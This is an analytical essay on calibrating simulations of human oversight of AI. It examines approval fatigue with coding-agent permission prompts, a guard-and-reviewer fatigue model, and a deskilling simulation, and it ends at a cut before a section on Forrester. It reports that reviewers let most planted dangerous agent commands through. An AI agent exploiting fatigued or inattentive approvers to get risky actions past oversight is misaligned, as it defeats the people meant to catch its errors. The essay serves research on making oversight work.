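# Calibrating simulations of human oversight of AI against measured data

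## Simulations of human oversight and the numbers they run on

Human oversight of AI is the work people do to keep an AI system's mistakes from causing harm. They approve or refuse its actions, check its output, and take over when it fails. To find out when oversight works, some researchers write programs that simulate reviewers checking a stream of AI outputs, then count the errors the reviewers miss. These programs need numbers, such as how often the AI is wrong and how quickly a reviewer tires. Good measurements exist for some of these, but modellers have often picked their own value for the rate at which attention or skill declines, and much of what they find depends on that value.

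### What overseers do

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor how an AI system works and what it produces, and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. Because the activity is deliberate, an organisation has to give someone the job and train them for it, and a person who just happens to be present doesn't count. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

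Oversight can reduce harm in three ways, which Gaube and colleagues rank by how much they demand of the overseer. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, and must know enough about the situation to do so safely. In error detection, the person spots a bad output and decides whether to override it. Synergy is the most demanding, because the person must override the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone so reliably that the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

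The most familiar case today is AI coding agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by running commands and editing files. Many ask the user for approval before running commands that could be risky. Users of one such agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at one large technology company, and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits before the agent starts, planning the task with it, watching it work, and reviewing the result. The developers rarely watched the agent work and talked most about reviewing the result, so a simulation of approval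 prompts leaves out much of their oversight.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users who approve one prompt after another stop looking closely, which is known as approval fatigue, and that people who rely on automation for a long time lose the skill they need to catch its mistakes. Their position paper draws on earlier research and does not measure either effect itself. The pressure that volume puts on reviewers is easier to document. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports that at one company where AI had sped up the writing of code, the share of proposed code changes that received at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

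### Why researchers simulate it

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that overloaded reviewers can stop scrutinising what they approve long before any particular failure gets past them. A company that relies on failures to learn how well its reviewers work may therefore wait a long time. Suppose one AI action in a thousand is dangerous and reviewers catch about 80% of the dangerous ones. To estimate this catch rate to within five percentage points at 95% confidence, the company needs about 250 dangerous actions, so its reviewers must check about 250,000 actions in total. The company also has to find out about the dangerous actions they missed.

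Loss of skill is also slow. According to Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, earlier studies of disuse imply that people lose half of a cognitive skill over weeks to months. Most experiments with AI assistance cover shorter periods. A long experiment would also be ethically difficult, because measuring the loss requires letting participants lose the skill. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) gives this as its reason for using a simulation, which can study the loss "without exposing human participants to potentially harmful deskilling conditions".

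Hospitals have a more practical reason to run simulations. An AI tool that moves urgent scans to the front of a radiologist's queue makes other patients wait longer, and several such tools in one queue can interfere with each other. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) describes a simulation of these effects for departments to use before they install the tools.

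### One reviewer, ten answers

A reviewer's **detection rate** is the share of real errors they catch, and their **false-alarm rate** is the share of sound items they wrongly reject. If a reviewer checks two wrong and eight sound AI-written answers, and rejects one of the wrong answers and two of the sound ones, their detection rate is 50% (one of two) and their false-alarm rate is 25% (two of eight).

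Describing a reviewer's performance requires both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. A reviewer who rejected all ten answers would have a perfect detection rate but a false-alarm rate of 100%. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute because the reviewer in the example judged seven of the ten answers correctly, while one who approved everything without reading would get eight right and catch no errors. Accuracy becomes more misleading as errors become rarer.

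Small false-alarm rates matter where volume is high. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of an automatic check on an AI agent's actions with a false-alarm rate of 1%, which produces an average of one false alarm per hundred harmless actions and 10,000 per million, all of which go into a person's review queue. The reviewer has a false-alarm rate too, and a simulation of the whole arrangement needs both rates.

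### From ten answers to a simulation

Now let the reviewer check 200 answers a day, 5% of them wrong. The detection rate starts at 80% and falls by 0.2 percentage points with every answer reviewed, so that the chance of catching an error in the *n*-th answer is

d(n) = 0.80 − 0.002 × (n − 1).

The program simulates the day one answer at a time. It draws a random number to determine whether the answer is wrong and, if it is, a second to determine whether the reviewer catches the error. The detection rate falls to about 40% by the last answer and averages about 60% over the day, so the reviewer catches six of the ten errors in an average day. A reviewer who never tired would catch eight. On any single simulated day, the reviewer may catch as few as four errors or as many as eight, so modellers run thousands of days and report the average and the spread.

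Even this small program contains decisions that are easy to overlook. Its author chose a straight line for the decline, which reaches zero after 400 answers, so a longer working day would need a minimum value. The author also has to decide whether the reviewer starts the next morning at 80% again, and whether a run of sound answers dulls attention more than a run of bad ones.

When a simulation has ten reviewers instead of one, and each takes the next answer from a shared queue when free, it becomes an **agent-based model**, a simulation in which many individual actors follow stated rules and their interaction determines the outcome for the group. ("Agent" here means any simulated actor, not an AI agent in particular.) If two reviewers go home sick, the other eight handle more answers each and end the day with lower detection rates, although no rule in the program mentions the group. Shoukat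 and Moghadas (2020), in *Agent-Based Modelling*, list the components of such a model as the agents, an environment in which they meet, and the rules they follow. Drawing on earlier work, they also explain that if a run of model A produces result R, it proves the statement "if A then R". The run does not show whether A resembles a real office.

### Where the numbers come from

A **parameter** is a number that the modeller must set before running the model. The modeller can measure it for the task in question, borrow it from another setting, or assume it. The values in the example are all assumed, and the table lists what could replace them.

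| Parameter | Value in the example | How to measure it for this task | Where to borrow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers per reviewer per day | 200 | Read the queue's log | A similar department |
| Share of answers that are wrong | 5% | Have experts recheck a random sample | The AI's score on a published test |
| Detection rate at the start of the day | 80% | Plant known errors among the first answers | Studies of inspectors or radiologists |
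| Decline per answer reviewed | 0.2 points | Plant known errors throughout the day | Studies of attention during long monitoring tasks |
| False-alarm rate | Left out | Have experts recheck a sample of rejected and approved answers | Studies of similar review work |

The same figure can be measured for one simulation and borrowed for another. Anthropic paid testers to work with its coding agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. For a simulation of people clicking through permission prompts, these rates were measured on the task itself, though the company was testing its own product and no real project was at stake. For a simulation of doctors checking AI diagnoses, they would be borrowed, and it is doubtful that they would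 apply. They also show how far off an assumed value can be, even one that looks as unremarkable as the 80% in the example.

### Calibration, verification and validation

**Calibration** means setting a model's parameters from measurements of the system it represents. **Verification** means checking that the program does what its author intended. **Validation** means checking the model's output against observations not used to set its parameters. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) illustrates all three. It simulates a hospital radiology department before and after the adoption of an AI tool that looks for blood clots in the lungs and moves suspicious scans to the front of the queue. The model, QuCAD, predicts how many minutes sooner patients with a clot get their report.

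Most of the simulation's inputs came from the department. The team used 527,234 records to work out how often a new exam arrived (every 2.17 minutes on average in working hours) and how long radiologists took to read one. The reading times, though based on measured data, also depend on assumptions, because the computer system had logged when a radiologist closed a case but not when they opened it. The team instead used the time between one closure and the next, left out gaps of more than an hour, and restricted the estimate to residents, who tend to read cases back to back.

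The team took the AI tool's accuracy from the summary that the manufacturer had filed with the US Food and Drug Administration, which reports that the tool flags 90.6% of scans with a clot and correctly passes 89.9% of those without one. The team simply assumed that radiologists read at the same speed with the tool as without it. The records could not show how many radiologists were available at a given moment. Staff estimated three or four, and the team ran the model with two to five.

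To verify the program, the developers had compared it with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. This kind of check catches programming mistakes, but a program can pass it without matching any real hospital. In the reviewer example, the equivalent would be to set the decline to zero and confirm that the program shows the reviewer catching eight out of ten errors.

To validate the model, the team compared its predicted savings with those observed at the hospital. The model predicted savings of 29.6 minutes in working hours and 2.1 minutes at other times, and the observed savings were 22.2 and 2.8 minutes. This is encouraging, because the model predicted a large saving when the department was busy and almost none when it was quiet. But the test is looser than it looks, because the uncertainty range around the observed 22.2 minutes runs from about 6 to 39, so a prediction of 10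 minutes would also have agreed with the data.

### From one queue to a whole population

In QuCAD, the radiologists wait for work and read scans, and the AI only changes the order of the scans. Other recent simulations deal more directly with how oversight degrades, at scales from one reviewer to a whole population. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a single reviewer who approves or rejects a coding agent's actions and becomes less reliable as requests accumulate. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* simulates 1,000 people who learn by solving tasks themselves and can lose skill when they hand tasks to an AI. Frigerio and colleagues model a population whose members choose between working with AI and working without it, and copy those who do better. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*,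 uses a closely related model to study when a population that has come to rely on AI can return to working without it.

All four need a rate of decline, and none of them measured it. Turan describes the reviewer's fatigue as "assumed, not fit to people". The 1,000-person simulation uses three chosen rates of skill loss and does not try to estimate the real one. Frigerio and colleagues cite half-lives from earlier research on disuse to interpret their timescale in weeks or months. Lambiotte sets the speed of skill change relative to how often people reconsider whether to use AI. Thompson and colleagues had by far the best data of the group, but their model has no parameter for fatigue.

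## How an assumed rate of decline becomes the result

Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* is the easiest of these simulations to analyze because its simulated reviewer follows a one-line formula. The paper's main result is that a coding agent can become less safe when a person has to approve everything it does. A few hand calculations come close to the paper's figures without using any facts about people.

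### The guard and the reviewer

Turan labelled 125 agent actions by risk, by hand, and deliberately included many hard cases. A program called the guard gives each action a risk score. Actions that score below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a human reviewer. The **escalation rate** is the share of actions that go to the reviewer. Lowering the threshold raises this rate, which readers can try with a slider on *Headroom*, the project's demonstration page. At full escalation, the reviewer sees all 125 actions.

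The reviewer exists only in the program. The chance that this reviewer catches a dangerous action is

r(l) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, l − C)),

where l is the number of reviews so far, counting the current one, and C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. A function like this, which gives a reviewer's chance of catching an error after a given number of reviews, is a **fatigue curve**. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25. The chance then falls by two percentage points per review, to 80% at the 35th action and 20% at the 65th, and stays at 20% for the rest of the queue.

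Turan ran the model with three values of C and recorded the share of dangerous actions that were executed.

| Reviews before tiring starts (C) | Safest escalation rate | Danger let through at full escalation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 39% |

In each case, the safest policy sends the reviewer only some of the actions. Safety rises and then falls as the escalation rate increases, a pattern that Turan calls an inverted U.

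### The last column by hand

At full escalation the guard's scores no longer matter, because every action goes to the reviewer. How much danger gets through then depends only on the fatigue curve and the order of the queue, so it is easy to estimate.

The chance of missing a dangerous action is 1 − r. For the first C positions in the queue it is zero. Over the next 40 positions it climbs in steps of 0.02 up to 0.80, and these 40 values add up to 0.02 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 16.4. That leaves 85 − C positions, each with a miss chance of 0.8. The average over the whole queue is therefore

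(16.4 + 0.8 × (85 − C)) / 125,

which gives 61% for C = 10, 52% for C = 25 and 36% for C = 50. Turan's figures are 69%, 57% and 39%.

The hand calculation comes out lower because it treats every position in the queue as equally likely to hold a dangerous action. Turan's higher figures mean that the dangerous actions sat somewhat later in the queue, when the reviewer was more tired. A small shift would explain the gap. If the first 12 positions held only harmless actions and the dangerous ones were spread evenly over the other 113, the same averaging would give 68%, 57% and 39%, each within a percentage point of the paper's figure. So the full-escalation results are the average of the fatigue curve plus a small correction for the order of the actions.

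### Where the peak comes from

The peak also depends on the guard, which lets some actions run without review below full escalation. A dangerous action that the guard lets run is certain to get through, so escalating it helps by giving the reviewer at least a 20% chance of catching it. But every extra review also pushes the actions behind it one place down the queue, where the reviewer is more tired. If the extra action is harmless, reviewing it gains nothing and makes the reviewer less likely to catch the dangerous ones that follow.

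Suppose that the 40 actions a guard scores as riskiest include 55% of all the dangerous ones, and that the riskiest 80 include 90%. Suppose also that the dangerous actions are spread evenly through any queue the reviewer gets, and that C is 25. The table shows how much danger gets through at different slopes, where the slope is how much the catch rate falls with each review after the 25th. Turan's slope is 0.02.

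| Slope | 40 actions escalated | 80 escalated | All 125 escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.002 | 45% | 13% | 8% |
| 0.005 | 46% | 19% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 47% | 27% | 39% |
| 0.02 | 48% | 42% | 52% |
| 0.04 | 52% | 51% | 58% |

With Turan's slope, escalating 80 actions (64% of them) is safer than escalating 40 or all 125, as in the paper. With a slope of zero, safety no longer peaks at partial escalation, and escalating everything lets no dangerous actions through. This holds for any guard, because a reviewer who never tires catches every dangerous action the guard escalates, and lowering the guard's threshold cannot increase the number it allows. The peak also disappears if the reviewer misses a fixed share of dangerous actions throughout, since each one sent for review then has the same chance of being caught.

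The row for 0.002 matters more in practice. This reviewer does tire, and by the end of the queue catches 80% of dangerous actions instead of 100%, but escalating everything is still safer than escalating 80. The recommendation therefore depends on how fast people tire, not just on whether they do, and in this example it changes somewhere between 0.002 and 0.005.

The peak appears only if the guard ranks actions better than chance and the reviewer tires quickly enough. If the guard scored actions at random, each extra review would be as likely as any other to concern a dangerous action, and the reviewer would still have at least a 20% chance of catching it. Full escalation would then be best, even with a steep fatigue curve. Turan had data on the first condition, the guard's ranking.

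### What Turan measured and what Turan assumed

Turan measured the guard's performance by comparing its scores with the hand labels, and found that it could not safely decide the hard cases alone. According to *Headroom*, the guard would have to escalate almost all the harmless actions as well to avoid missing any dangerous one. If a missed danger is far worse than an unnecessary question, the best policy on these data is to escalate nearly everything. Turan also measured how well labellers agreed on what counts as risky, but used language models in place of people.

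The measurements therefore support escalating almost everything if reviewers don't tire. Turan arrives at 64–72% only after adding an assumed fatigue curve. This correction might be right, since real reviewers do get tired, but its size comes entirely from the formula.

Besides its slope, the curve assumes that Turan's reviewer starts out perfect, never takes a break and has a catch rate that never falls below 20%. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, people's catch rate fell from about 17% to about 5%, so Turan's reviewer catches more when most exhausted than the people in that test did when fresh. The tasks differ, and a reviewer whose whole job is to check actions may well do better than someone who wants to get on with their own project. But if Anthropic's rates did apply, full escalation would let through between 83% and 95% of the danger, compared with 39–69% in Turan's table.

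Turan says openly in a note on the demonstration page that the inverted U rests on a simulated fatigue curve and is "not a human study". In the paper, Turan calls for a human study to replace the assumed curve with a measured one. Turan is less careful elsewhere, introducing the result on the same page as a finding that "fell out of measuring" the guard's judgment and stating it in the paper's title as a fact about oversight. Someone who reads only the title will probably believe that Turan observed reviewers getting worse.

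### Borrowing the curve from another simulation

Turan credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to earlier work, including *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026). Zhang and colleagues trained a program, FALCON, to decide which images an AI should classify and which it should pass to a human expert, given that the expert tires. Their expert is also simulated, so the paper doesn't supply the missing measurements. The simulated expert's accuracy first rises during a warm-up period, then falls along an S-shaped curve to a minimum.

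For each simulated session, the program draws the numbers in this curve at random from ranges the team chose. The minimum accuracy is 40% to 50% for a standard set of images in 100 categories, 60% to 70% for slides of colon tissue, and 30% to 40% for judging the emotion in a photograph. Zhang and colleagues say such numbers can come from the psychological literature, but they did not fit the ranges to anyone's performance on these tasks. Three pathologists had labeled the colon slides, but the team used those labels to establish the right answers, not to measure how the pathologists' accuracy changed over a session.

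Training on a wide range of invented experts is reasonable for their purpose, because they wanted an algorithm that copes with many kinds of tiring expert. They also tested it on experts whose accuracy stays above 80% throughout, and it still did best. Their results show that a program can exploit fatigue if fatigue follows curves of this kind. They don't give Turan an estimate of how quickly people get worse at reviewing an agent's actions. Turan's curve also has a different shape, with no warm-up and a straight-line decline. When one simulation paper cites another for its fatigue curve, the assumption can start to look established even though no paper in the chain has tested a reviewer.

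### The same output in either world

If people who review agent actions tire quickly enough, it is safer to show them only some of the actions, but if they hardly tire, it is safest to show them everything. Turan's program, run on the same 125 actions with the same settings, returns the same curve in both cases because nothing in it depends on real reviewers. The curve's peak is therefore a **circular result**, an output that follows from the chosen rules or parameters whatever the real world is like, and so cannot support them.

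Probability theory makes the point exact. The likelihood ratio of an observation is the probability of seeing it if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. To update a belief, one multiplies the odds on the claim by this ratio:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that reviewers tire fast enough to make full escalation the worse policy, which gives odds of 3 to 2, or 1.5. They then learn that Turan's program, with its fatigue curve as written, produces a peak at 64%. The probability of that output is the same whether the claim is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1, the odds stay at 1.5, and they should still believe the claim with 60% probability.

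Unlike a simulation that assumes a rate of decline, a study that plants known dangerous actions in real reviewers' queues can move belief in the claim up or down, because its outcome depends on what reviewers do. Suppose the study has a 90% chance of finding a steep decline if the claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false. If it finds one, the likelihood ratio is 9, which raises the odds from 1.5 to 13.5 and the belief to about 93%. If it doesn't, the ratio is one ninth and the belief falls to about 14%.

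One objection is that modellers don't choose their curves at random. Turan presumably assumed that reviewers tire because there is evidence that people do. Zhang and colleagues cite decades of research on the vigilance decrement, the decline in attention during long monitoring tasks. If modellers tend to choose steep curves where people really tire quickly, a steep curve is weak evidence that people tire quickly.

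That is true, but the sign comes from the modeller's knowledge, and one could get it by asking the modeller without running the program. In *Evidence and Knowledge from Computer Simulation*, the philosopher of science Parker (2020) argues that a simulation's output can be evidence about the world, but that it is usually evidence that other evidence, already built into the model's equations and inputs, supports the conclusion. Parker compares it to a pathologist telling a patient that a tumour is benign. The patient has learned something, but only because the pathologist has examined the tissue.

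A weather forecast works in this way. Its starting conditions come from recent observations of the atmosphere, and its equations come from well-tested physics. If yesterday's weather had been different, the program would have received different inputs and produced a different forecast. The hospital model of Thompson and colleagues has a similar connection to its subject, since a quieter department would have produced different arrival records and a smaller predicted saving. In Turan's model, the guard's scores have such a connection, but the fatigue curve does not. The research on vigilance supports a slope above zero but doesn't favor 0.02 over 0.002, and those two slopes lead to opposite advice in the example with the made-up guard.

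A simulation can be informative even when some of its numbers are assumed. Another of Parker's examples, based on real research in astronomy, concerns a hypothetical planet beyond Neptune. The astronomer has to guess the planet's mass and orbit, then simulates how its gravity would affect smaller icy bodies. The result is evidence for the planet because the equations of motion are well tested and the simulation reproduces an unusual pattern of orbits that astronomers had already observed but could not explain. Turan's simulation has no comparable observation to explain. If a company's records showed that more danger got through after it began to escalate everything, a fatigue model could help explain the increase, and would then compete with other explanations, such as a change in the kind of work the agents did.

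### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo reaches the same conclusion from a different theory of evidence. *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2019) holds, as a minimum requirement, that a claim has not passed a severe test if little or nothing was done that would have refuted it. *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction* (Mayo and Spanos, 2006) gives a fuller definition with two conditions. The data must agree with the claim, and if the claim were false, the test would very probably have produced a result that agreed less well with the claim. In their example, a student's very high score on a difficult exam is good evidence that the student knows the material if it would be extraordinary for someone who didn't know it to score as high.

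Turan's curve meets the first condition, because a peak below full escalation agrees with the claim that too much review makes a system less safe. It fails the second completely, because the program would have printed an equally favourable curve even if real reviewers never tired.

The agreement between the two approaches is informative because they conflict in other cases. Mayo (2014), in *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt*, attacks the view that the likelihood ratio measures evidence, using an example from the statistician Richard Royall. The top card of a shuffled deck turns out to be the ace of diamonds. A normal deck gives this card with probability 1/52, while a trick deck of 52 aces of diamonds gives it for certain, so the draw favours the trick deck by a factor of 52. Royall accepted this and added that one may still doubt the trick deck on other grounds. Mayo objects that whatever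 card turns up, one can invent a matching trick deck afterwards, so a method that counts this as strong evidence does nothing to guard against error. The dispute doesn't affect Turan's case, where the likelihood ratio is 1 and the severity is zero.

Mayo's worry does apply to how people build simulations, though. A modeller who tries several fatigue curves and publishes the one with the most striking peak has done something close to choosing a hypothesis after seeing the data, as in Mayo's trick-deck example. There is no sign that Turan did this, but the published output would look the same either way. Parker (2008), in *Computer simulation through an error-statistical lens*, proposed applying Mayo's approach to simulations and argued that it could considerably improve how scientists evaluate their models.

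Turan's program does severely test the narrower claim that this guard combined with this fatigue curve produces a peak. If that claim were false, the run would have produced no peak. An "if A then R" claim like this can still be useful.

### More runs, more reviewers and narrow error bars

Modellers often respond to doubts about a simulation by running it more times, each time with a different seed, the number that starts the program's sequence of random draws. The results vary slightly, and an error bar over seeds shows how much the average could still change with more runs.

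In the full-escalation case with C = 25, if 50 of the 125 actions are dangerous and each run shuffles the queue, the share of dangerous actions let through averages 51.5%, with a standard deviation of about six percentage points between runs. The 95% error bar on the average is about 1.3 points either way after 100 runs and about 0.13 after 10,000. Halving the slope to 0.01 lowers the average by about 13 points, to 38.7%, with an error bar about as narrow. More runs cannot show which average is closer to the truth, because the slope is an input to every run.

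Ecologists have had this argument about their own models. White, Rassweiler and colleagues (2013), in *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results*, point out that a modeller can obtain any level of statistical significance by choosing the number of runs. The test is also pointless because the programmer already knows that the two versions of the program differ. They describe a model of a rocky reef whose developers compared three formulas for how lobsters feed, using about 24,000 runs. The difference was overwhelmingly significant, but the developers concluded from looking at the simulated reefs that the choice of formula had little effect. White and colleagues recommend reporting the size of a difference instead, and Troitzsch, in *Analysing Simulation Results Statistically*, gives similar advice for simulations in the social sciences.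 Even a large difference between two policies in a model may not exist outside it, so Turan's peak could be large and still be wrong.

Adding simulated reviewers doesn't test the assumed rate of decline. A thousand reviewers who all follow the same fatigue curve only give a more precise average of that curve. The modeller could give each reviewer a different slope, say between 0.01 and 0.03, which would look more realistic and widen the spread of results, but the modeller would have chosen that range too, and a real slope of 0.002 would fall outside it. Zhang and colleagues draw their experts from ranges like this and average their results over three models trained with different seeds. The averaging shows whether their training method gives stable results, but not whether real experts fall within the ranges.

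The three runs in Turan's table vary only C, one of the curve's three numbers, and share the same slope and minimum. The safest escalation rate hardly moves as C goes from 10 to 50, which can give a similar false impression of robustness. With C at 125 or more, the reviewer would get through the entire queue without tiring and the peak would disappear.

Even for the measured part of the paper, an error bar can leave out the main source of uncertainty. *Headroom* reports a score of 0.374 ± 0.002 for the guard's errors, averaged over different thresholds. With only 125 actions, a simple error rate of that size would have a standard error of about 0.04, so ±0.002 is far too small to cover the uncertainty about how the guard would do on a different set of actions. Labelling more actions would reduce that uncertainty, but to learn more about fatigue, Turan would need records of real people reviewing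 actions.

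## When the formula fixes the result at every parameter value

Setting the slope of Turan's fatigue curve to zero makes the peak disappear, which shows how much the result depends on that number. If the slope is wrong, that is a **parameter error**, a wrong number in an equation that may otherwise be sound. Trying other numbers shows how much such an error matters. A **structural error** is an equation of the wrong form, such as one that leaves out something real people do. Trying other numbers can't reveal it, because every run uses the same equation. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, by Di Santi and Florida, contains a clear example, in which thousands of runs agree for a reason that can be found with a few lines of algebra.

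### A thousand people and an AI

Di Santi and Florida wrote their simulation in NetLogo, a programming environment for agent-based models. Each of its 1,000 simulated people has six skills, scored from 0 to 1. At every step a person gets a task that calls on some of these skills, and either does it alone or uses the AI. Doing it alone raises each skill involved by

0.05 × (1 − s) × r,

where s is the current level of the skill and r is how much of it the task demands. A person with a skill of 0.5 who faces a demand of 0.8 therefore gains 0.02. With the AI, the 0.05 becomes 0.00105 and the gain is about 0.0004. Repeated AI use also makes skills decay, at a rate of 0.002, 0.003 or 0.004 in the main runs, and makes people more inclined to use the AI again. From time to time the program switches the AI off to measure how well people do without it.

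The main output is an index of how far people and AI together beat the better of the two alone. If Q_H is the performance of the people alone, Q_A that of the AI alone and Q_HA that of the people with the AI available, then

index = (Q_HA − max(Q_H, Q_A)) / max(Q_H, Q_A).

In the paper's invented example, an operator diagnoses 70% of faults correctly, the AI 80%, and the two together 92%, so the index is 0.12 / 0.80 = 0.15. Di Santi and Florida call a positive index with no loss of human skill "amplification".

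Di Santi and Florida never got a positive index from the original model. With a decay rate of 0.002, people who used the AI for everything scored exactly 0, and people who hardly used it scored −0.265. People who used it for some tasks scored between −0.083 and −0.006, depending on the settings. Lowering the decay rate to zero raised the index only to −0.021. They then ran 2,640 combinations of decay rate, AI reliability, AI adoption, and the speed at which dependence on the AI builds up and fades. The index stayed negative in all of them, even when the decay rate was negative, which meant that using the AI made people more skilled.

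### Why no setting could succeed

In the original model, the result of a task done with the AI is roughly the AI's own result. If people use the AI for a share p of their tasks, the performance of the group is

Q_HA = p Q_A + (1 − p) Q_H.

Q_HA is a weighted average of Q_A and Q_H, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two, and the index cannot rise above zero whatever the value of p. For example, with Q_A = 0.7, Q_H = 0.6 and p = 0.5, Q_HA is 0.65 and the index is about −0.07.

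The decay rate affects Q_H and, through people's habits, p, but not the bound. If people became skilled enough for Q_H to overtake Q_A, the tasks they still gave to the AI would bring the average below Q_H instead. The index was therefore certain to be negative whether or not real people gain from working with AI, so 2,640 negative results are no more evidence on that question than one.

When the AI is the better of the two, the formula simplifies to

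index = −(1 − p)(1 − Q_H / Q_A),

so the index gets closer to zero if people improve, but also if they hand over more of their work. The paper's results fit this. The best score for people with mixed habits, −0.006, came from the setting with the strongest pull towards the AI, and it beat the −0.021 that Di Santi and Florida obtained by removing skill decay altogether.

The search over decay rates had a second obstacle. The published figures imply that the AI in those runs scored 1.0. If performance means the share of tasks done correctly, no team could have beaten that score under any formula.

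The derivation assumes that people hand over tasks without regard to how well they would do them themselves. Suppose a person gets 95% of easy tasks right and 25% of hard ones, half the tasks are easy, and the AI gets 70% of both kinds right. The person averages 60%. If the person keeps the easy tasks and gives the AI the hard ones, together they get 82.5% right, which is better than either alone, even though neither helps the other with any task. The simple average leaves out this way of getting a positive index. It also leaves out the possibility that a person could improve the AI's answer, for instance by catching its errors, which is the purpose of oversight.

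### The reported ceiling

The formula gives the index an upper bound of 0. Di Santi and Florida call the highest index in the sweep, about −0.068, a structural ceiling, but it is only the maximum for that set of runs. Their own tables contain higher values: −0.028, −0.021, −0.006 and, for people who use the AI for everything, 0.

The paper does not explain the gap. The sweep also varied the AI's reliability and used parameters with different names, so its runs may not be comparable with those in the tables. The sweep may also have calculated group performance differently. In the search over decay rates, the reported group scores are higher than the average of the AI's score and the people's, weighted by the share of tasks each did. With no decay, people used the AI for 76% of tasks and scored 0.71 without it, which gives a weighted average of 0.93, but the paper reports 0.98. This could happen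 if people kept the tasks they were good at. Using the weighted average for all nine decay rates gives an index between −0.065 and −0.073, close to the sweep's −0.068. If the sweep used that average, it would explain both the sweep's figure and why none of its results were positive, though this is a guess from the arithmetic.

### Adding the missing term

Di Santi and Florida suspected that the problem lay in the structure, and tested this by changing the rule for tasks done with the AI. The result of such a task became

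Q_A + α Q_H Q_A,

where α sets how much a person's own skill adds to the AI's work. With α at zero, this is the old rule. They tried values of α from 0 to 2 with an AI reliability of 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and the index was positive in 556 of 1,215 runs, with a maximum of 0.504. It turned positive at an α of about 0.25.

Algebra gives this threshold too. The group now scores p(Q_A + α Q_H Q_A) + (1 − p)Q_H. If the AI is at least as good as the people, the index is positive when this exceeds Q_A, which requires

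α > (1 − p)(Q_A − Q_H) / (p Q_H Q_A).

For the illustrative values p = 0.5, Q_A = 0.7 and Q_H = 0.6, the threshold is 0.05 / 0.21, or about 0.24. It is close to the reported 0.25 partly by luck, because the threshold falls to 0.06 if people use the AI for 80% of tasks and rises to 0.95 if they use it for 20%. The paper doesn't give the spacing of its α values. Nine values in steps of 0.25, with three reliabilities, three patterns of use and 15 repeats, would make exactly 1,215 runs, and in that case 0.25 was the first value above zero.

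The new term can also produce impossible scores. With the same illustrative values, any α above 0.71 gives tasks done with the AI a score above 1, which is impossible if the score is a success rate. Di Santi and Florida acknowledge that performance measures usually have limits, and describe the term as a structural test rather than a law of human-AI cognition, but they don't say whether the program caps the scores. They also found no positive index with an AI reliability of 0.9, which they attribute to a strong AI being harder to beat. The formula already accounts for that, and for p = 0.5 and Q_H = 0.6 it gives a threshold of α = 0.56, well within the range they tried. A cap at 1 could explain the discrepancy in this example, since the group would then score at most (1 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.8, below the AI's 0.9.

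We can learn as little about real teams from the positive results as from the negative ones, because Di Santi and Florida chose α without data. But the extended model improves on the original, which implicitly fixed α at zero, by making α a parameter that an experiment can estimate. The experiment would measure the accuracy of people alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same tasks. The invented figures of 70%, 80% and 92% would give an α of 0.12 / 0.56, or about 0.21, if the operator used the AI on every task. Real data could also give a negative value if people overruled the AI mostly when it was right.

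### How far the authors' defence holds

Di Santi and Florida say they are testing whether their metrics can tell different kinds of reliance apart, not estimating how fast people lose skill. They add that the missing positive values are a diagnosis of how their model combines people and AI, and "not a weakness of the metric framework". Much of this is fair, since they found and reported the structural limit themselves and changed the equation to check it. People who accept whatever an AI produces also can't do better than the AI on those tasks.

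The defence doesn't cover their broader suggestion that genuine amplification may be much harder to obtain than the usual performance measures imply, because that is a claim about real teams. Their own runs add no evidence for it, but they do cite a relevant 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that people and AI together often fail to beat the better of the two alone.

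The test of the metrics is also weaker than it looks. Besides the amplification index, the paper uses a dependency ratio D, equal to Q_A / Q_HA, a reliance index, equal to 1 − D, and the rate at which unaided performance changes over time. Whenever the AI is better than the people, the amplification index equals 1/D − 1, so any one of the first three metrics can be calculated from any other. The rate of change should have added information, but it was within 0.0004 of zero in every case the paper reports. In the search over decay rates, people ended with an average skill of 0.33 at the highest rate and 1.00 with no decay, and the metric showed no decline in either case. This is probably because Di Santi and Florida averaged it over the end of each run, when skills had already settled. An employer who used it that way could conclude that workers were keeping their skills when most of the loss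 had already happened.

### Forrester's world model

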